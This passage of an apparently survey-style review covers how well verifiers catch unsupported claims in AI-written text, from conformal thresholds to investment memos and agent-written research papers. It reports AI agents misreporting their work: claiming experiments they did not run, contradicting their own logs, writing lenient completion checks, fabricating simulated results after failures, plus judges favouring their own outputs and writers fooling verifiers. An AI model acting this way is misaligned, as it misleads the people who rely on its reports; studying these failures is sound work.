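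A flag rate of zero can mean that the verifier missed every error. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model judge of transaction agents that flagged nothing in one set of data. If the judge missed every error there, its catch rate on that data is also zero, and with no false alarms the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Only human labels can then show whether the text contains errors.

A safer method is to have people label a sample of the text being audited. Suppose they find that 12% of the sample is unsupported, and the verifier flags 9% of the sample but 10% of the whole text. This suggests that the whole text is slightly worse than the sample, so the estimate rises from 12% towards 13%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* examines a version of this method called PPI++, in which the share of the one-point difference added is set to minimise the variance of the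 estimate. The calculation does not use the verifier's error rates.

### Choosing a catch rate in advance

Someone who only needs to find bad citations can skip the true rate and instead decide what share of them the verifier must catch. Goo and colleagues do this with a method called split conformal prediction. AttrScore gives each citation a score from 0 to 1 for how likely the passage is to support the sentence, and a rule flags every citation at or below a threshold. The method sets the threshold as follows:

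1. Collect citations that people have labelled unsupported, say 99 of them, and score each with the verifier.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose a catch rate, say 90%, and multiply it by one more than the number of citations, rounding up if necessary. Here, 0.9 × 100 = 90.
4. Use the 90th lowest score as the threshold.

With *n* labelled citations and a share *α* that the user is willing to miss, the threshold is the *k*-th lowest score, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*) rounded up.

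The proof makes one assumption, called exchangeability, which is that a new unsupported citation is of the same kind as the 99, so all orderings of the 100 scores are equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank. It falls at or below the threshold if it is among the 90 lowest, which has a probability of 90/100. Ties can only raise this chance, because the rule also flags scores equal to the threshold. Adding one in step 3 matters when labels are scarce. With 25 labelled citations and a target of 90%, the threshold caught 85% without the added one and 92% with it.

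This argument doesn't require a good verifier, because a poor one achieves the same catch rate by flagging more supported citations, which gives the user more to review. The 90% catch rate is an average over possible sets of labelled citations, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold with a lower catch rate.

The researchers set their threshold with QASA, a collection of questions about research papers. They paired each of 1,375 claims with a wrong passage from the same paper and chose 0.42, the threshold needed to catch 90% of these mismatched pairs. It also caught 90% of similar pairs that they had held back, and it flagged only 3.3% of OpenScholar's citations and 6.1% of PaperQA2's. It caught 37% of the 71 contradicted claims from SciFact.

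The mathematics was correct, but the two sets of citations contained different kinds of error. A wrong passage from the same paper is often about something else, and AttrScore gave these pairs an average score of 0.20. Passages that contradict a claim share its subject and much of its wording, and they averaged 0.50, so many contradicted claims scored above the threshold. Even a threshold set to catch 98% of the wrong passages caught only 61% of the contradictions. To catch 90% of the contradictions, the researchers had to raise the threshold to 0.83, which flags about 46% of the literature systems' citations. They consider contradictions close to the hardest case and expect real errors to fall between the two sets in difficulty.

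They advise users to reset the threshold using at least 200 flagged citations from their own system that people have labelled. The method needs unsupported citations, but a sample of flagged ones leaves out the hard cases, which are the unsupported citations that the verifier passed. A random sample would include them, but if 5% of citations are unsupported, people would have to label about 4,000 to find 200.

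### How reliable the human labels are

All of these figures treat the human labels as correct. Huang and colleagues tested that assumption on research reports written by models. They recruited PhD-level specialists, each with a first-author paper in the relevant field, and had models answer research questions the specialists had proposed. The specialists judged 40 claims per report. The researchers also hid claims with known answers among the items, making up a quarter of everything the specialists saw. Some of these were narrow facts the researchers had confirmed, and about four times as many contained a planted error modelled on real failures, such as swapping cause and effect or stretching a finding to another field.

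The specialists working alone correctly judged 60.8% of the claims with known answers. The final test set had 143 such claims, 120 of them with planted errors, so flagging every claim would have scored 84%. The specialists got about 56 wrong, and at least 33 of those had planted errors.

The researchers then changed the specialists' task from labelling to auditing. A verifier agent checked the same claims, and wherever it disagreed with the current label, it submitted a verdict with its evidence. The specialist accepted the change only if the agent's case was stronger than the existing one. Accuracy rose to 80.4% after the first round, 85.3% after the second and 90.9% after the third, with a stronger agent each time. The first round went as follows:

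| Before the audit | After the audit | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | Specialist still right | 44.8% |
| Specialist wrong, agent right | Specialist corrected | 22.4% |
| Specialist wrong, agent right | Specialist still wrong | 5.6% |
| Specialist right, agent wrong | Specialist holds firm | 13.3% |
| Specialist right, agent wrong | Specialist misled | 2.8% |
| Both wrong | Specialist still wrong | 11.2% |

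The specialists rejected most of the agent's mistakes, and the specialists and agent together did better than either alone. But they corrected none of the claims that both had misjudged, because only a disagreement prompts a second look. Some of the later improvement may come from familiarity, because the same people reviewed the same reports several times.

The researchers then used the audited labels to test verifiers. The catch rates in the table below are approximate, calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall. GPT-Researcher is a general research agent that the researchers repurposed as a verifier, and DeepFact-Eval is their own agent.

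| Verifier | Accuracy | False-alarm rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 63% | about 75% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 59% | about 80% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 1% | about 20% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 12% | about 75% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 8% | about 80% |

VeriScore and SAFE judge claims from search excerpts and tend to flag a claim when the excerpt doesn't show whether it is true. DeepFact-Eval's lead is probably real, but the test may favour it because two of the three agents whose evidence the specialists audited were versions of DeepFact-Eval. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated revisions can make the labels reflect the tendencies of the agents involved.

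Errors in human labels distort the measured quality of a verifier, and they account for a larger share of its apparent errors as the verifier improves. If 20 of 100 claims are unsupported and annotators notice only 12, a perfect verifier will flag all 20, but eight of those flags will count as mistakes. Its measured false-alarm rate will be 8 out of the 88 claims labelled as supported, or 9%.

This seems to have happened on SciFact, the dataset used for the recall and specificity figures above. DeepFact-Eval agreed with 84.6% of the SciFact labels it was tested on. Huang and colleagues then re-examined only the disagreements and put its accuracy at 94.7%. That figure is probably too high, because such a review can raise a verifier's score but never lower it, and it misses cases where the verifier agreed with a wrong label.

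The specialists had to search the literature and judge long, technical sentences, which is much harder than comparing one claim with one passage. The 60.8% should therefore not be taken as the error rate of human labels in general. Human labels remain a reasonable standard for such short comparisons, but a single unaided reading is too weak a standard for whole research reports.

### Tests with planted errors

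When researchers plant the errors themselves, a test has known answers and doesn't rely on anyone's judgement. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) altered citations in excerpts from American appeal briefs filed before 2022, and added model-written summaries of what courts had held. Their best verifier, a GPT-5 agent with access to legal databases, caught 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which combines the catch rate with precision, was 55.0%. These two figures imply a precision of about 41%, so more than half of its flags were wrong by the test's labels.

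The agent caught 95.2% of altered quotations, 83.2% of misstated holdings and 52.8% of wrong page numbers. It missed wrong page numbers partly because free sources often lack the page breaks of the printed law reports.

Planted errors in references give a similar picture. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested verifiers on 2,526 bibliography entries, some genuine and some with faults such as an invented title or a swapped list of authors. These results come from one part of the set:

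| Verifier | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% |
| GPT-5.1 with database look-ups | 97% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% |

These false-alarm rates would be a serious problem in practice, because bad references are much rarer in real papers than in the test. If 2% of references were bad, about one in six of Gemini's flags would be correct, one in ten of Sonnet's and fewer than one in 35 of DeepSeek's. Access to databases did not solve the problem, because the models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, and each database lacks many real papers. Sonnet's false-alarm rate more than tripled when it could use a look-up tool. Most models were also more likely to flag papers published after their training data ended, and GPT-5.1 flagged 76% of genuine references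 from 2024 and 2025.

Text used in a test with planted errors may also contain errors that nobody planted, so correct flags can be counted as false alarms. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, had people review 25 flags that counted as false alarms under their answer key, and none was a clear false alarm. Most of the flagged answers contained a different, genuine error. The legal agent likewise found mistakes in the original briefs. A false-alarm rate from such a test should therefore be read as an upper limit. The catch rate applies only to errors like the planted ones, and a model's own errors may be subtler than a swapped name.

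### Models that judge their own family

Many developers use one company's model both to write a text and to check it. Whether this hides errors seems to depend on where the errors come from.

Selvam and Ghosh took questions with supporting passages and changed one fact wherever it appeared, for example turning a 48% rise in attendance into 35%. Models from OpenAI, xAI and Google answered from the altered passages. The same three models then judged every answer against the original passages, so the researchers could compare the model that wrote an answer with the other two on that same answer. On average, a model caught the planted error in its own answers 0.5 percentage points less often than the others did, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points less to 1.7 points more. The models may differ, since Gemini caught its own errors about 6 points more often than the other judges did,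 while GPT and Grok caught theirs nearly 4 points less often.

Other experiments did find that verifiers were more lenient towards their own answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) gave verifiers wrong answers to questions about medical images without revealing which of six models had written them. A verifier was more likely to accept a wrong answer it had written itself, even after adjusting for each verifier's overall leniency and how convincing each model's errors were. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports the same bias in problem solving, towards both a model's own solutions and those of its family. The more alike two models were, the more of each other's wrong answers they accepted.

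The source of the errors can explain why these results differ. In the experiment with altered passages, the error came from outside the model, and the judge was given the correct passage. In the other two, the error came from the model's own reading of an image or its own reasoning, and the same model is likely to make that kind of error again when it checks the claim. A verifier from another model family should therefore help most with claims that need inference or background knowledge, and least when the task is only to compare a sentence with a passage.

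Using several judges is a weaker safeguard than it appears, because different models make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifiers used in training, cites a finding that nine frontier judges provide about as much information as two independent ones.

### When a tool leaves out what it did not search

A verifier can also work correctly and still approve a false claim because its evidence is incomplete. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) found this in a research assistant for a historical archive at the Pilsudski Institute in New York. The archive has 4,772 documents dated 1920, but the search tool returned at most 20, and its output began with "Found 20 document(s)". An agent that reads this may report that the archive has 20 such documents, and a verifier that compares the report with the tool's output finds no error.

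In an experiment with 40 such cases, Jeffries gave three recent models the same search results in two wordings. The first was uninformative, like the original, and the second stated the tool's limits. Across 1,200 runs, the second wording reduced three kinds of unsupported claim. The share of answers that overstated how much of a document the tool had searched fell from 100% to 8%. Wrong totals fell from 62% to 0%, and estimated page numbers presented as certain fell from 100% to 20%.

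Jeffries then wrote 30 false answers of these three kinds and gave each to three verifiers. The verifiers accepted the answers in all 90 checks with the uninformative output and rejected them in all 90 with the fuller output.

The verifiers had arguably applied the usual definition of support, since they were asked only whether the tool's output supported the answer. To test this, Jeffries took 46 false answers that agents had actually written and varied both the question and the evidence. Two verifiers judged each answer:

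| Question to the verifier | False answers accepted, tool output only | False answers accepted, missing facts added |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

Asking about correctness did not help without the missing facts, and the facts helped only partly while the question was about support.

Better wording made little difference in a fourth kind of case. The archive numbers its documents and its page scans separately, and agents gave a document number as a scan number in 94% of answers even when the output labelled it as a document number. Jeffries recommends having software reject the wrong type of number. These rates do not show how common such problems are, because the cases came from one system and were chosen for known faults. The fuller wording also included instructions, such as not to tell the user that a term is absent, so the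 added facts may not explain the whole effect.

A verifier may not receive the document it is meant to check. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted typing errors, reversed claims and absurd phrases in academic papers and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. It found 18 of 30 in batches labelled small and 4 of 144 in batches labelled large. In the large batches, it also reported errors that were in none of the papers, including a "telepathic squirrel", and gave page numbers for them. Failed downloads are a more likely cause than batch size, because the model had to fetch every paper from a link, and the large batches had eight papers each while one of the small batches had seven. The researchers describe a collapse with batch size but acknowledge that they cannot rule out failed downloads. Searching the papers for each reported phrase would have exposed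 the invented errors.

### Fixed rules or a model's judgement

That phrase search is a rule-based check, meaning that ordinary software applies fixed steps and gives the same result every time. Supporters of rule-based checks argue that a model should never be used to decide anything that ordinary software can decide.

*From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for this view. Its tool, ARATest, checks a claim about results by turning it into a calculation on the table that reports them. One published paper states that a method trains a model 8.4 times faster than its rival. ARATest divided the two training times in the paper's table and got 8.66, a gap too large for rounding to explain, and that paper's authors confirmed the error. A reader would probably not notice it, since neither ratio appears in the table.

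The researchers also planted 553 errors in result tables from two papers. ARATest caught all of them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna caught 342, and a version with a calculator caught 319, although it rarely used the calculator. None of the three reported an error in the 19 correct cases. GPT-6 Luna gave the same verdict in all five runs on only 396 of 504 cases.

The scoring partly explains the gap. The model got credit only if it identified the planted error, and in 127 of its 211 misses it had correctly rejected the claim because of another wrong number. It correctly judged whether the claim was true or false in 458 of the 504 cases. That is still a modest result, because the claim was false in 485 cases, so rejecting every claim would have scored higher.

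ARATest's perfect score also depends on someone having already translated the claim into the right calculation. In a separate test on 243 claims from 33 sets of research files, an AI agent produced a faithful translation with usable evidence for only 54, and ARATest reached a verdict on 40. Four of its eight rejections were due to problems in the papers or their data. The other four were due to mistakes in the converted files, such as swapped column headings, which rerunning the test would not correct. The strict number checker described earlier similarly failed to certify many numbers that people could trace.

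The main argument for using models as verifiers is that support depends on meaning. Goo and colleagues found that claims shared about the same number of words with passages that supported them as with passages that contradicted them. The AttrScore model gave the supporting passages an average score of 0.83 and the contradicting ones 0.50. Rules also miss errors in areas that seem well suited to them. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), a rule-based verifier caught 31% of wrong values for formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. Asking the model the same question eight times and flagging inconsistent answers caught 67%. However, only the rule-based verifier could also supply a reference value to replace the wrong one.

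Another argument against using models as verifiers is that a writer can learn to fool them. In *Checking the Checkers*, Llama-3-70B wrongly accepted answers consisting of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase 81% of the time on average, and GPT-4o did so 15% of the time. This matters most when developers train a writing model to satisfy a verifier, because training will reward whatever the verifier accepts.

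The evidence favours dividing the work as SAURON does, with software for exact comparisons and a model for questions of meaning. Goo and colleagues do the same when they repair a flagged citation. A word-matching program proposes another passage, and AttrScore checks whether that passage supports the claim before the citation changes. The program ranked the right passage first in 69% of cases on QASA and used almost no compute. In the systems' real answers, though, there was no better passage to cite for most unsupported claims.

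*GauntletScore* (2026) uses several models to judge each claim and a fixed rule to combine their answers, so a user can trace how it reached a verdict. It matches the best published checkers on LLM-AggreFact, a public test of checking claims against documents, but no combining rule can correct a mistake that all the models make.

Kim and colleagues tested a third arrangement on their bibliography entries, in which a rule-based tool settles the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The combination caught 99% of the bad references with a false-alarm rate of 3.7%, compared with 43% when Sonnet could call the same tool freely. The researchers developed the tool alongside the test, so they treat this result as an upper limit. Even at that limit, only about one flag in three would be correct if 2% of references were bad. If flagging a real paper cited with the wrong venue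 or authors counts as a false alarm, the ranking changes, and the rule-based tool does better alone than with Sonnet.

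## Experiments in which all permitted sources are known

When a verifier searches the open web and finds no support for a claim, the claim may have no source or the search may have missed it. Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by limiting the writing model to a fixed set of files and having the verifier check claims against the same set. A claim is then unsupported if nothing in the files establishes it. The verifier can also check claims that something is absent from the files, since it can search all of them.

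The verifier still has to find the right passage, which may be a single table cell in a long filing, and decide whether it concerns the same quantity as the claim.

### Investment memos written from company filings

Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, had four AI agents write 1,440 memos about 30 large companies, one per agent for each company and quarter from 2023 to 2025. For each memo, they gave the agent a bundle of official documents containing the company's quarterly or annual filing, its earnings release and, where available, presentations and transcripts of calls with investors. They asked for 900 to 1,200 words plus a table of key figures, and told the agents to use nothing outside the bundle and to state when information was not disclosed.

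The researchers split the memos into 77,272 claims. A program then checked each claim against the same bundle, using fixed rules instead of a model's judgement. Before it compared two figures, it checked that they concerned the same company, period, measure, accounting basis and unit. It gave each claim one of five labels:

- *Verified*: matching evidence supports the claim.
- *Partly verified*: the evidence supports the central statement but not every figure or detail.
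- *Unverified*: the program could not settle the claim from the evidence it found.
- *Refuted*: matching evidence contradicts an important part of the claim.
- *Not applicable*: the claim is an opinion, a disclaimer or something else that has no factual answer.

The program refuted only 1.17% to 1.77% of claims, depending on the agent. The share is much larger if unverified and partly verified claims also count as unsupported:

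| Agent | Refuted | Refuted or unverified | Refuted, unverified or partly verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 1.8% | 7.0% | 33.5% |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 1.3% | 11.8% | 54.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.2% | 9.1% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3.8-flash | 1.2% | 7.9% | 45.3% |

Codex has the highest share in the first column and the lowest in the other two, so whether it ranks as the worst agent or the best depends on the definition used. The totals used to calculate these shares include "not applicable" claims. Excluding those claims raises the shares in the last column to between 41% and 59%.

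The last column overstates the writers' errors, because the program often failed to match a figure that was in the bundle. Luo and colleagues publish all 47 labels for a memo that Codex wrote about the retailer Home Depot. One sentence in the memo gives five figures, including gross profit and earnings per share. The program matched three and labelled the sentence partly verified, although it verified four of the same five figures elsewhere in the memo.

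The program also missed errors in that memo. In a section on the latest quarter, Codex gave sales of $52.8 billion for building materials, $51.8 billion for décor and $48.6 billion for hardlines. Home Depot's total sales for the quarter were $39.7 billion, so these must be annual figures. The program labelled all three claims partly verified. It also verified a figure of $19.8 billion for operating cash flow in the "current period". That is about half the quarter's sales, so it is probably another annual figure.

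It is not known how common such misses are. People reviewed 200 of the refuted labels and confirmed 188 (94%), so most of the contradictions are real. The researchers also audited a sample of verified labels, but the paper has unfilled placeholders where the results should be. Without those results, the catch rate is unknown, and readers can't use the correction formula given earlier to estimate the true rate. The four agents' memos have 33,878 verified claims and 1,063 refuted ones, so if just 3% of the verified claims were actually contradicted, the number of contradicted claims would roughly double.

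The refuted rate also leaves out some serious errors by design. An investment practitioner who read some of the memos closely found events from after the quarter stated as fact. A bundle for one quarter usually has nothing that contradicts such a statement, so the program tends to label it unverified rather than refuted. The practitioner also found figures from the wrong row of a table, and memos that treated operating cash flow and free cash flow as the same thing.

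### From wrong claims to unreliable memos

Someone who relies on a memo needs to know whether any of its claims are wrong. Although fewer than 2% of claims were refuted, between 37% and 41% of the memos had at least one refuted claim.

This follows partly from the number of claims. If each of *n* claims has the same probability *p* of being wrong, and errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one is wrong is therefore:

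1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 50 claims has an independent 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 39%. Lowering that chance to 5% would require an error rate of about 0.1% per claim.

Luo and colleagues give this formula but do not use it to predict their results, because they expect errors to cluster. Comparing its predictions with what they observed shows how strongly the errors cluster. The predictions below use each agent's refuted rate and average number of claims:

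| Agent | Claims per memo | Memos with a refuted claim, predicted | Observed | Refuted claims per affected memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 63.2 | 68% | 37% | 3.0 |
| Claude Code | 49.8 | 47% | 41% | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek | 48.4 | 43% | 40% | 1.4 |
| Qwen | 53.3 | 47% | 41% | 1.5 |

The formula's estimate is only a few points too high for three agents, but much too high for Codex, because many of Codex's errors occur together in the same memos. For example, if 100 memos contain 50 errors, 50 memos are affected when no memo has more than one error, but only ten are affected when each of them has five.

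In the Home Depot memo, a single oversight produced a group of refuted claims. Codex stated in three sections that growth in comparable sales, a standard measure for retailers, was "not disclosed", although the earnings release gives it as 0.8%. Across all its memos, Codex wrongly stated 132 times that a figure was not disclosed. These statements make up a third of its refuted claims. The other three agents made this mistake twice in total. Without these claims, Codex's refuted rate would be about 1.2%, close to the other agents' rates.

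When refuted claims are clustered, more memos have none, but the affected memos contain more of them. The program refuted six or more claims in each of 25 Codex memos, while no other agent had more than one such memo. A reader who finds one refuted claim in a Codex memo can expect about two more.

These memo-level figures count only refuted claims. Refuted and unverified claims together average four to six per memo, so few memos would probably pass a rule that every factual claim must be verified.

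### Papers written by research agents

When an AI agent runs its own experiments, the sources for its results are the files it leaves behind, such as code, logs and output tables. The source set is closed in that any result the agent claims to have produced should be in those files.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked ten scientists, most of them linked to US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. The scientists' proposals yielded 15 open problems in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Nine agents each attempted all 15, submitting a total of 135 papers with their code and logs. The agents could search the web for background, but the instructions required every number in a paper to trace to an entry in the logs.

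GPT-6 Astra judged each paper four times against an integrity checklist written for that paper's problem. The researchers took the majority verdict on each item, and a paper had to pass every item to pass overall. Of the 135 papers, 21 passed. GPT-6 Astra itself wrote 11 of the 21, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote six and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote four. None of the 90 papers by the other six agents passed.

Many of the 114 failed papers had several faults. The paper did not match the code in 90 cases, and reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence in 85. In 68, the agent claimed to have completed work it had not done. Only two papers presented values typed into the program in advance as if the program had computed them.

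The same arithmetic applies to the memos and to a checklist that allows no failures. Each paper had about 18 items, and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 89% of them. If its failures had been independent, only about 12% of its papers would have passed every item. In fact 40% did, because the failures were concentrated in some papers. If the pass mark had been 90% of items, 31 papers would have passed instead of 21.

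The agents had chances to catch these faults themselves. Whenever an agent stopped, the researchers relaunched it to review its own work, up to five times. They read the records of 64 submissions and found lenient self-checking in 58. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned a set of experiments but left four out of the program that launched them. It then based its completion check on the launcher's list instead of the original plan, so the check missed the four experiments and reported that all 41 runs were finished.

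Expert review gives only limited support to the judge's integrity verdicts. The original scientists each read three agent-written papers and listed their faults, and the judge agreed with 83% of the major weaknesses that the checklists covered. But the scientists were reviewing the papers as science and did not trace numbers through the logs. The 83% figure also includes only faults that the scientists raised, so it does not measure how often the judge objects to something acceptable.

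*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), an older experiment, found more outright invention. Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was given ten machine-learning research tasks, and in eight of them it reported results based on synthetic or placeholder data. The execution logs showed that this often happened after an experiment failed to run, for example because a software component was missing. The agent generated simulated results instead of reporting the failure, even when explicitly told not to.

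Human reviewers could catch some of these cases from the paper alone. One noticed a score of 0.65 for random guessing, which should have been close to 0.5. The model judges found more because they could also read the code and logs. In a separate count, people confirmed faked results in more than half of the ten papers from each of two research systems. They checked only the problems the model judges had flagged, so they may have missed others.

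The drop from eight in ten tasks to two hard-coded cases in 135 papers suggests that newer agents invent results less openly. However, the two figures are not directly comparable because the tasks, judges and definitions differ. An agent can also claim work it never did without typing a fake result into its code.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues used the *Into the Unknown* papers for the hand-checked numbers described earlier. They also reanalysed the official judge's verdicts item by item. Items on whether the paper matched the code failed 52% of the time, compared with 38% for items on whether numbers could be traced and 1% for items on hard-coded values. In a typical failure, a paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, or ten repeated runs when there were nine.

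Of the 256 numbers checked by hand, 45 were settings or extraction errors, not results. People traced 158 of the remaining 211 to the right result, found 47 in the files only as something else, and could not find the other six at all. So 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers (89%) were misattributed. The sample included extra numbers that the researchers' automatic checker had certified, and adjusting for this lowers the figure to 81%, the "four in five" given earlier. With the same adjustment, about a quarter to a third of all results were unsupported.

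In one paper, the agent reported an accuracy of 0.9992 for its new method, but that was the accuracy of the baseline, the existing method that the new one was meant to improve on. In another, the agent reported a standard deviation from a different experiment as an error rate. In a third, the agent wrote that its method increased the number of quantum operations by a factor of 1.57, but the matching entry in its files recorded that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

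The six numbers with no source were not necessarily invented, because an agent might have calculated a number while writing and not saved it, or copied it from earlier literature. A real number in the wrong place can mislead readers as much as an invented one. For example, the 0.9992 was the baseline's result but was reported as the new method's.

The sample also covers only part of what the official judge examined. It excludes whole numbers, such as the "ten" in "ten runs", and does not test statements about completed work. The four-in-five figure therefore doesn't show that the false claims of completed work in 68 papers were also mix-ups.

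Both people who labelled the numbers were on the research team, but neither saw the checker's verdicts. On 48 numbers that both labelled, their agreement score was 0.75, rising to 0.89 after the first annotator revised four labels to fit the written rules. When the first annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers, a quarter of the labels changed, always towards "wrong source", so the sample, if anything, understates misattribution.

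### A checker with decoys

Since a simple search of the files misses nearly all misattributed numbers, the strict checker built by Alfaqeeh and colleagues also compares the surrounding words. It uses no language model and works in four steps:

1. It takes each number with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent from the paper, together with nearby words. For a number in a table, these are the row label, column heading and caption.
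2. It searches the agent's result files for values that round to the same number. It ignores code and notes, since a number that the agent merely wrote down is not evidence that an experiment produced it.
3. It scores each match by how many words the claim's context shares with the entry's label and file name.
4. It repeats the scoring with ten decoys, which are slightly different numbers put in the same sentence.

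If *C* is the set of words around the claim and *E* is the set of words describing the entry, the score is:

s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

The numerator is the number of shared words. The denominator is the square root of the number of distinct words in the two sets combined, multiplied by the square root of the number of words around the claim. If the claim has four words around it and the entry has four, with three in common, the score is 3 / (√5 × √4), or 0.67. If the entry had 30 words and the same three in common, the score would fall to 0.27. Dividing by the combined count keeps long, general entries from matching every claim.

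To be certified, a number must score at least 0.12 and higher than all ten decoys. The decoys are the original number shifted up or down by 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units in the last decimal place. For 0.4583, they range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. If a decoy scores as well as the original number, the match could easily be a coincidence.

In one paper, an agent wrote that half-chain entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. The files had an entry named "half_chain_entropy_bits" with the value 0.87487. This entry scored 0.38, every decoy scored lower, and the checker certified the number. In another paper, an agent gave 0.1000 as the result for one version of its method. That value appeared 24 times in the files, so a simple search would have accepted it. The best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, and the checker did not certify the number. People who labelled the two numbers agreed with the checker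 on both.

The word score and the decoys protect against different errors. Among the hand-labelled numbers, the word score alone raised the share of accepted numbers that were traceable from 77% to 92%. The decoy test did not raise it further, because few of the labelled numbers matched by coincidence. Of the numbers that the researchers had deliberately made wrong, the word score alone certified 18.9%, and the full checker certified 1.3%.

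The full checker certified 85 numbers, of which 78 were traceable. Of the 29 certified numbers from papers that the researchers had set aside until the rules were final, 27 were traceable. A certificate is therefore good evidence that a number came from the result the paper describes, though the experiment may still be flawed.

A missing certificate means much less than a certificate does, because people could trace most of the numbers that the checker did not certify. The researchers examined 37 traceable numbers that it missed, all of which were correct in the paper. For 18, another entry, often a line in a log, scored higher than the right one. For 13, the right entry scored just below the threshold, typically because the sentence contained several numbers and the extra words lowered the score. The other six came from dense tables in which the decoys matched equally well.

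A language model makes nearly the opposite errors. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same sentence and the same three best-matching entries that the human annotators saw. The table treats every number that a method did not accept as flagged:

| Method | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Number appears anywhere in the result files | 6% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | about 5% |
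| Checker with word score and decoys | 87% | 51% |

The model rejected all six numbers that had no source but accepted 19 of the 47 that were misattributed. The checker accepted seven of these 53 unsupported numbers, but it failed to certify about half of the traceable ones. This false-alarm rate would be nearer 65% across the papers as a whole, because the sample included extra certified numbers.

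The two work well together. On results not used to tune any method, people could trace 51 of the 52 numbers that both accepted. An editor could accept numbers that pass both and have a person check the rest. Some writing systems, described later, check numbers during drafting.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran the checker on 99 of the 135 papers. It certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% in those of the other seven agents. These figures should not be converted into flag rates. In Claude Fable 5's papers, for example, the checker failed to certify 92% of the numbers, but only 3% appeared in no result file. The true share of unsupported numbers probably lies between the two.

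The official judge rated Claude Opus 5.5's papers almost as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the checker certified only 14% of the numbers in Opus 5.5's papers, even though almost all of them appeared somewhere in its files. The results may differ because the judge had only two or three items per paper on tracing numbers and so looked mainly at headline results, which Opus 5.5 may report more carefully than the rest. The researchers examined 14 of the uncertified numbers and found that some were traceable and others were in no file, but the sample was too small to settle the question.

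### A second judge passes twice as many papers

The official judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also the highest-scoring agent, so it might have favoured its own work or that of other models in its family. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the same prompt and checklist. GPT-6 Astra had passed six of the 30 on integrity. Opus passed 12, made up of five of those six and seven that GPT-6 Astra had failed.

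This was not due to random variation between runs. When either judge regraded a paper, it gave the same answer on more than 90% of items. The two judges agreed on 81% of the integrity items, but their chance-corrected agreement score was only 0.38.

On average, Opus failed only 5.4 percentage points fewer of the items in each paper, but a paper fails if it misses a single item, so a slightly more lenient judge can pass many more papers. Lee and colleagues also found that small differences on items could change a paper's verdict when they ran each judge four times on 52 papers. Opus gave more consistent answers than GPT-6 Astra on individual items but less consistent verdicts on whether a paper passed the integrity check.

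Both judges found the fewest failures in papers by OpenAI's agents and the most in papers by open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Favouritism by GPT-6 Astra therefore cannot fully explain why OpenAI's agents did best. Opus was most lenient relative to GPT-6 Astra on papers by Anthropic's agents, but with 30 papers this could easily be chance. The judges also ran in different software with different access to files, which may explain part of the gap between their results.

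Nobody checked which judge was right when they disagreed. Papers that had passed the first time made up a larger share of the 30 than of the full set, so using the second judge on the full set would not necessarily double the total of 21. The 21 in 135 is best read as the result of one judge applying one strict checklist. The ranking of the agents' developers is more reliable than the pass rate.

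### Health conclusions checked against reviews the models could not read

An experiment can have a fixed reference answer without limiting models to a known set of sources. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions from Cochrane reviews, in which experts gather the studies on a medical question, assess their quality and draw a conclusion. The models had to answer each question by searching the web and the scientific literature. In the main test, software hid the Cochrane review and anything published after it so that the models could not copy the answer.

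The researchers split each answer into facts and compared them with the hidden review. They labelled a fact supported if the review confirmed it, contradicted if the review conflicted with it, and not supported otherwise. Depending on the system, 45% to 84% of answers contained at least one contradicted fact, and nearly all contained at least one that the review did not support.

These figures measure whether claims agree with experts, not whether the model's sources support them. Suppose a model accurately reports the result of a trial that the Cochrane reviewers excluded as unreliable. The trial supports the claim, but the review may not mention the result or may conclude the opposite. In the investment-memo experiment, the same statement would pass if the trial were in the bundle. A "not supported" label in the Cochrane test therefore cannot be counted as the same failure as an unverified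 claim in the memos.

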